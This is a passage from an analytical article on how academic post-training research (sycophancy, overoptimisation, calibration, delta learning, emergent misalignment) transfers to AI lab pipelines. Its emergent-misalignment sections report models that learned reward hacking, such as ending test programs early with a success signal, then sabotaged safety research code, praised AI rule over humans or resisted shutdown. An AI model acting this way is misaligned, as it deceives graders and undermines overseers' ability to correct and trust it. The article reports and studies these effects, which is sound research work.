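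Small models can also produce false negatives. In the same project, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited abilities and think such methods might work on stronger models, but a group that can afford only small models would discard the methods.

### Alignment methods on models up to 4.7 times larger

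In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study, in which the agents' methods had to work on several tests at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, without copying answers from a stronger model. For each fault, three to five public benchmarks measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

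closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that moves from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.00. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fraction closed on each benchmark, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each fault to a larger model and tested it on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

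| Model used in the search | Larger model | Size ratio | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 2 | Prompt injection, sycophancy, reward hacking |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.7 | Hallucination |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Phi-4, 14 billion | 3.7 | Privacy violations |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | 4.5 | Deception |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | 1.8 | Jailbreaks |
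| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Phi-4, 14 billion | 2 | Concealing uncertainty, social bias |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Phi-4, 14 billion | 4.7 | Power seeking |

The methods still helped in all ten cases. In four of them, the larger model also came from a different family, which makes the result more convincing given the earlier results with random rewards on Qwen. But the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 is 29 times that size. The training was also still a short extra stage on a finished chat model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a lab may well apply afterwards.

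Much of the success probably depended on using several benchmarks. In a separate run on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output, the agents could optimize for only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4 per cent on another, but made a third worse and barely changed a fourth. When three teams did the same with jailbreak benchmarks, the winners' average improvement on unseen tests was close to zero. An academic method that scores well on one safety benchmark may therefore fail on another, even when the model's size stays the same.

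The headline results also leave out a drop in scores for following instructions, which fell under all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A lab would be unlikely to accept that in a product. A method failed the capability check only if a score fell by clearly more than the measurement error, which was large because each test had only 200 to 300 questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a retitled version of the study, says only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

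The methods' benefit transferred better than their ranking. For two faults, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and tested them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a reasonably good method, and finding the best one added little. With only four methods tested for each fault, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier evidence that rankings are fragile.

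### The search on an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint

The study's best-known result comes from a much larger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Chen and colleagues gave this checkpoint to agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, which tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

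The agents searched for a dataset on the Claude checkpoint itself, training it and measuring it again after each attempt, rather than bringing a method from a small model. The result shows that a small dataset, chosen by trial and error on a frontier-scale model, can greatly change that model's measured behaviour. It provides no evidence about whether a dataset chosen on another model would have done the same. Even combined with the tests on larger open models, it therefore does not show that methods found on a 2-billion-parameter model work on Claude.

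One finding from the small models would have been a poor guide, because a lab relying on it might not have tried a search over data alone. On sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, an unrestricted search closed 26.4 per cent of the gap, while searches that could change the data but had to use plain SFT closed no more than 6 per cent. Chen and colleagues concluded that the training objective mattered most in that case. With Opus 4.8, the agents could change only the data, yet they closed 65 per cent. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the tests differ and the report does not specify which training method the Opus run used.

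In the comparison between 65 and 72 per cent, the 65 is probably too high because it is the highest of more than 50 noisy scores on the same audit that guided the search. The audit also covers just ten faults, and many others can occur in production training.

The limit on added refusals can matter even more. Chen and colleagues ran similar searches directly on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 per cent and the best rejected one scored 48.0 per cent. A slightly different rule about refusals could therefore have more than doubled the reported improvement.

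On its web page about the study, Anthropic calls the 2,400-example solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure" but does not specify what the ratio measures. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, a French press report, took it to mean 15,000 times fewer training examples, which would imply that Anthropic's production procedure uses about 36 million. But the ratio could equally refer to tokens, computing time or cost, and the technical report's account of the experiment does not mention it. Chen and colleagues compare their dataset only with the published preference data of Tülu 3 and Llama 2, which is two to three orders of magnitude larger. The 15,000 figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much data Anthropic uses.

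### Emergent misalignment from insecure code to production environments

A stronger example of transfer began with research outside the labs. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI rule over humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. An open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same effect less often.

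In a control that later turned out to be important, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and training on the same code did not produce the broader misbehaviour. What the model learned depended on the code's context as well as the code itself.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect in open models as small as 0.5 billion parameters that were trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on incorrect advice in several fields had the same result in GPT-4o, and that reinforcement learning could also cause it in the reasoning model o3-mini when the grader rewarded bad answers. OpenAI also found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o, associated with a "toxic persona", that could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour. Training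 on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

These experiments showed that the effect occurs in lab models, but the researchers had deliberately chosen bad data or rewards that a company would not knowingly train on. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for production models. One cheat was to end a test program early with a success signal, so that the grader would count a wrong solution as correct.

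The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. It attempted sabotage in 12 per cent of cases when asked to work on the code of a safety research project. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks. Most open RLHF studies measure their results in chat, so they could miss this kind of misalignment.

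The experiment used real environments, but it differed from a normal production run because Anthropic told the model about the cheats, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and selected environments in which they worked. The 12 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a released Claude model would sabotage code.

The remedy, called inoculation prompting, follows the same logic as the computer-security control. During training, the prompt includes a statement that cheating is acceptable in this task. Cheating is then consistent with the instructions, so rewarding it does less to reinforce a general tendency to break rules. In Anthropic's experiment the model still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) had shown that the technique also works in supervised fine-tuning,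 where requesting an unwanted trait in the training prompt makes the trait weaker when that prompt is absent. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

Outsiders can copy the design of Anthropic's experiment but cannot repeat it, because the model and the environments are private. The closest open evidence is an earlier paper, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and several smaller models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an answer with the keywords that a grader looks for. After this training, GPT-4.1 resisted being shut down and gave dangerous advice, while the effects in open Qwen models were weaker. These results support the link between cheating and broader misalignment, but the models learned to cheat by imitating written examples. The results do not show that a model that discovers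 cheats during reinforcement learning would change in the same way or as much.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Delta learning is a training method that moved from an academic paper into a complete recipe. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Both answers were often worse than what the 8-billion-parameter model could write itself. After training, it matched Tülu 3's average on 11 tests, although much stronger models, including GPT-4o, had supervised Tülu 3's preference data.

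The explanation is that SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers would pull a better model down towards their quality, whereas DPO moves the model away from the weaker answer and towards the stronger one. If going further in that direction leads to still better answers, the model can outperform both of the models that generated its training data.

The Allen Institute used the idea for the preference stage of *Olmo 3*. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it, as the hypothesis predicts.

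The method needed changes for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, where the team also wanted pairs chosen by an AI judge. The team first updated an older pipeline with stronger models and a stronger judge, but this brought no improvement. When every candidate answer is good, the preferred and rejected answers differ too little, so the team made sure weak answers remained in the pool. Preferred chat answers also tended to be longer, so the team limited the difference in length to keep the model from becoming wordy.

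Delta learning thus carried over to another base model and to long reasoning. The Olmo 3 work did not test the method's most surprising claim, that a model can learn from two teachers weaker than itself, because Qwen3 32B was a strong teacher for both sizes of Olmo 3. Some of the method's inventors also worked on Olmo 3 and knew how to make it work. A company that had only the paper might have stopped when the stronger judge failed to help.

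### What differed between the cases

| Finding | First setting | Later setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correction | Qwen3-4B with weak labels | Claude Sonnet 4, production data and software | No detectable gain |
| Methods against ten faults | Open models, 2–7 billion parameters | Open models, 4–14 billion | Still helped; no test of later training stages |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o and a Qwen model, insecure code | Anthropic's production coding environments | Occurred, after researchers had supplied the cheats |
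| Inoculation prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | The same environments, then Claude's training | Worked in the experiment; effect on released models unpublished |
| Delta learning | 8-billion-parameter model | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Helped, after changes to the data |

Model size does not explain the pattern. Emergent misalignment appeared in models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to the labs' own, while Wen and colleagues attribute the failure of label correction to Claude Sonnet 4's weak preferences on the production data, not to the model's size. The two findings also had to meet different standards. Emergent misalignment is a claim that an effect exists, so Anthropic only had to produce it in the later experiment and could arrange favourable conditions. Label correction had to improve a system that Anthropic had already optimised, on data that nobody had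 selected to suit the method.

None of these cases supports applying a figure measured on a small model to a larger training pipeline. Training on the same insecure code examples affected GPT-4o much more than the Qwen model. The later experiments usually changed the measure as well as the model, so the larger setting has no figure comparable to a PGR of 0.78 or a 20 per cent rate of bad answers.

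The two training methods with the clearest histories each depended on a condition that a lab can check before training. Label correction needs a strong model with clear preferences about the pairs, and delta learning needs a clear difference in quality within each pair. Anthropic, for example, could have measured Sonnet 4's preferences on a few hundred production comparisons. When a small study identifies such a condition, that finding is more useful to a lab than the size of the gain on a 4-billion-parameter model, because the lab can test the condition with little effort.

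## How often lab reports confirm academic findings

Companies' technical reports and accounts of incidents often mention effects that researchers have studied in open models. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many such findings labs later confirmed, which would give outsiders a base rate for judging the next one. One obstacle is that researchers publish what worked, so knowledge of failures is scattered across bug reports, blog posts and discussion threads, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs.

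Readers can still trace individual findings from an early source to what labs have since disclosed. Six of the best-known findings had quite different outcomes.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Some of the main evidence that human feedback makes assistants sycophantic comes from Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust.

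To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the team optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so the direction of the effect varied even within one lab.

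On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

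An invented example shows how harmless additions can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives 1.6 to an answer that corrects the user and 1.0 to one that agrees, while the click signal gives them 1.0 and 2.0. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on clicks, the correction scores higher, at 1.48 to 1.20. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable answer scores higher, at 1.40 to 1.36. The order flips when the click weight passes 0.375, so two changes that each add 0.1 to the original click weight could pass when tested separately but fail together.

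OpenAI's account confirms that a reward built from human approval can push a deployed assistant towards sycophancy. It does not confirm that RLHF does so in general, because the main reward worked against sycophancy. OpenAI does not disclose what that main reward consists of. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training without the approval-based reward.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, narrows the claim further. It counted only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. The researchers graded answers from three public preference datasets and calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus how often it was less agreeable.

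| Dataset | Who chose | All claims (points) | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where users strongly favoured agreement even when the user's moral claim was invalid. This fits OpenAI's account, since Chatbot Arena records the choices of ordinary users, as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who chose.

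Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect outside training. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. An open RLHF experiment without profiles or memory does not capture this effect.

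The Meta team also tested AI judges, which matter more now that labs such as DeepSeek score answers against written criteria. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. A lab ran these experiments, but it used public data and open models, so they provide no evidence about how Meta trains its own products.

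### Overoptimisation in DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI measured the standard overoptimisation curves against an artificial gold reward model. DeepSeek encountered the problem while training a product. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that preference rewards were used only in the last 400 steps of R1's training because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, which an appendix documents. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, it used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

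This strongly confirms that overoptimisation occurs in a large modern pipeline, and in the same direction as in the small experiments. But DeepSeek also made its decision because retraining reward models would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the timing, which is that preference rewards become feasible only once earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. We therefore can't treat the 400 steps as a measurement of where quality peaks.

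It is also hard to tell how much the 400 steps improved R1's answers. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its V3 model judge pairs of answers using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a chat test with an AI judge. R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage. GPT-4 judged the test instead of V3, but the two models were given similar instructions. Part of the 17-point gain may therefore reflect habits that this kind of judging favors. Checking that would require human raters or a test with a very different format.

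### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's share of correct answers and its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

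The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration came from OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training and found the base model much better calibrated. But *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the training method, citing competition and safety, so readers cannot tell which stage of post-training made calibration worse.

An open recipe allowed researchers to compare calibration after each training stage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to DPO's loss, which is not *proper*, unlike the loss used in pretraining and SFT. A proper loss is lowest when the model's probabilities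 match the true frequencies.

A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose answer A is right for 70 per cent of the questions that look alike to the model, answer B is right for the rest, and q is the probability the model gives to A. The average SFT loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

and its lowest point is at q = 0.7. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a correct answer earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1. With a KL penalty and a starting point of q = 0.7, the odds of A over B for the ideal model become (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.4/β). With β = 1, q rises to 0.78. With β = 0.1, it rises to 0.99, though A is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Two labs could both damage calibration, one slightly and the other severely, because of a single setting.

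Two other papers measured calibration in commercial models and got different results, which can both be right because they tested different models on different questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93 per cent of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time at similar confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 21 per cent for GPT-4o, which fell to 7 per cent after a correction based on the confidence of an open base model. Neither paper compares a commercial model with its own base version, so neither can show what post-training changed.

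Meta publishes base and finished versions of its Llama models, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of RLHF either. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that Meta does not release the checkpoints in between, so the comparison also captures the effects of instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes. The small open recipe is therefore more informative than Meta's release, at least about the cause. OpenAI's report supports the direction of the effect for one large model.

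### Longer answers

OpenAI had already noted in its early projects on summarisation and web-based question answering that answers grew longer after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of RLHF's apparent success the added length explained. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets and compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after training, so any remaining improvement could not come from length alone.

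| Dataset | Length before and after PPO (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate against SFT, standard PPO | Win rate against SFT, length reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions answered from the web) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The last column comes from a control in which PPO ignored the reward model and maximised

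reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, and one of 156 tokens earns 1, whatever it contains. This did about as well as the learned reward models. Length cannot be the whole story, though. On WebGPT, the length-trained model averaged only 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the model towards more descriptive answers because padding would have moved it too far from its starting point. OpenAI models acted as the judges, and they may favour long answers themselves.

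DeepSeek took precautions against length bias when training and testing R1. It selected the 66,000 pairs for R1's helpfulness reward model so that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. In tests with an AI judge, it submitted only R1's final summary, to reduce the advantage of long answers. The Allen Institute also limited length differences in Olmo 3's preference data. These precautions are good evidence that the developers expected length bias, but they do not show how strong it would have been otherwise.

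The precautions may not have removed the length bias either. Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in their preference data. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Across their experiments with changes to PPO, answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

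Long answers from a reasoning model don't by themselves indicate length bias. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although it had no reward model. DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model working through problems at greater length. To detect length bias in a current assistant, a researcher needs to examine the final answer separately from the reasoning.

### PPO, DPO and the return to online reinforcement learning

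The Stanford group that invented DPO reported that it matched or beat PPO on small models. Meta reached a similar conclusion for Llama 3, which for a time seemed to settle the academic debate between the two methods. A member of the Llama 3 team, whom Lambert quotes in Interconnects, gave several reasons for the choice. Only one, that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had performed best, was about which algorithm trains a better model. The loop was also reproducible, and people working on code or mathematics could feed their data into it independently.

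Other companies chose differently that year. Apple used an online reinforcement learning algorithm for its foundation models, while NVIDIA used a variant of DPO that accounts for reward scores. Lambert advised readers not to fixate on such choices, which he believed mostly reflected new teams' preference for simplicity. He thought DPO was easier to scale but online reinforcement learning could reach better performance.

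After R1 appeared in January 2025, most leading disclosed recipes dropped DPO. Finbarr Timbers writes in Interconnects that developers moved preferences into the reward for the reinforcement learning stage. This change does not establish that PPO is better than DPO, because the labs changed more than the algorithm. Much of the reward now came from programs that check answers, and DeepSeek used GRPO instead of PPO. Nobody had rerun the 2023 comparison on the new pipelines and found that DPO lost.

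Lambert expects DPO to work with verifiable rewards too, and suggests that researchers neglect the combination because it is "intellectually less appealing". If fashion influences the choice of method this much, as Timbers also suspects, a method's disappearance from lab reports is weak evidence that it performs worse. Meta's direct test is the best lab evidence on how the methods rank, but it covers only one pipeline in 2024.

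### A thousand examples

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper mainly from Meta, argued that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples are enough to turn a strong base model into a good assistant, because the base model already has the knowledge and SFT only teaches it how to present its answers.

DeepSeek used 804,745 examples in R1's main SFT stage:

| Subject | Examples | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
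| Code | 211,129 | 7,435 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,928 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The general examples alone outnumber LIMA's by 178 to one, and the whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* used more than ten times as many examples. LIMA's number understates what developers now use by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

It is less clear whether the original claim was wrong, because labs now use SFT for more than presentation. R1's first step, SFT on a few thousand examples, comes closer to testing that claim. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but reasoned worse, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. As LIMA would predict, a few thousand examples were enough to improve the form of the answers.

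Examples have also become easier to produce. In 2023, a person usually had to write or choose each good example, so labs had reason to use as few as possible. For R1, DeepSeek produced about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling from an earlier checkpoint and keeping correct answers. A lab that can generate examples this easily will use many of them even if each extra one helps only a little, so we can't infer from the number it uses how few would be enough.

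### The findings side by side

The table adds two findings that earlier experiments have tested, emergent misalignment and the dispute over new abilities. The eight findings in the table were selected from well-known ones, so the share that labs have confirmed does not estimate how often labs confirm academic findings in general.

| Finding | Early source | Did it come from a lab? | Later or closest lab statement | Verdict | Kind of claim supported |
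|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback can cause sycophancy | Sharma and colleagues | Yes, Anthropic | OpenAI: user clicks probably contributed in GPT-4o | Confirmed in part | Existence; direction for clicks |
| Too much training on a reward model lowers quality | Gao and colleagues | Yes, OpenAI | *DeepSeek-R1*: preference rewards kept to 400 steps | Confirmed | Existence and direction |
| Preference training harms calibration | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Yes, OpenAI | The same report, without naming the stage | Confirmed in part | Direction, for one model |
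| Reward models favour long answers | Singhal and colleagues, after OpenAI had seen answers lengthen | Partly | *DeepSeek-R1*: lengths balanced in preference data | Confirmed in part | Existence |
| DPO matches or beats PPO | Rafailov and colleagues | No | Meta preferred DPO for Llama 3; later recipes dropped it | Confirmed in part | Ranking, in one pipeline |
| About 1,000 SFT examples suffice | LIMA | Yes, mainly Meta | *DeepSeek-R1*: 804,745 examples | Contradicted, if read as covering reasoning | None |
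| Narrow bad training causes broad misalignment | Betley and colleagues | No | OpenAI and Anthropic produced the effect in their own models | Confirmed | Existence |
| RLVR mostly draws on existing abilities | Yue and colleagues | No | NVIDIA's ProRL team: only where the base model is already well trained | Confirmed in part | Direction, still disputed |

Lab reports mostly support claims that an effect exists, and sometimes claims about its direction. The only ranking in the table held at one company for a limited time. The reports give almost no support to claims about the size of an effect. OpenAI's calibration plot comes closest, but it covers a single model whose training is secret. OpenAI did not publish how much more sycophantic the April update was, or how much of the change came from user feedback clicks.

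### Why a tally would mislead

Half of the findings in the table began in company research, and a fifth partly did. When OpenAI confirms something Anthropic found, that is useful evidence that the effect isn't limited to one company. It is weaker evidence that university experiments on small models predict what happens at labs, which is what a tally would have to measure. Emergent misalignment is the clearest case in the table of labs reproducing a finding that began outside them.

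Selective publication can distort the count even if every published statement is accurate. Suppose labs privately confirm half of 100 academic findings and contradict the other half. If they publish 80 per cent of the confirmations and 20 per cent of the contradictions, outsiders see 40 confirmations and 10 contradictions, an apparent confirmation rate of 80 per cent. If the findings concern embarrassing faults, labs may instead prefer to publish the contradictions, and reversing the two rates would give 20 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows which pattern is more common. Many findings can't be counted either way because no lab has mentioned them, and these are the least likely to appear in a set like this one.

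Labs' silence about a method that works is equally hard to interpret. Olmo 3 used preference pairs made from a stronger and a weaker model. Timbers suggests that the largest labs may not need this technique, which would explain why few people cite it. Lambert replies that perhaps the labs "don't tell us".

Public failures lead labs to disclose details they would otherwise keep private. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the April update, promised changes to training and to the model's hidden instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller post that followed within days. In that second post, OpenAI disclosed the click-based reward and admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. If its testers had caught the problem before launch, outsiders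 would probably never have learned that the company trained on those clicks, and the table would lack its best-documented confirmation.
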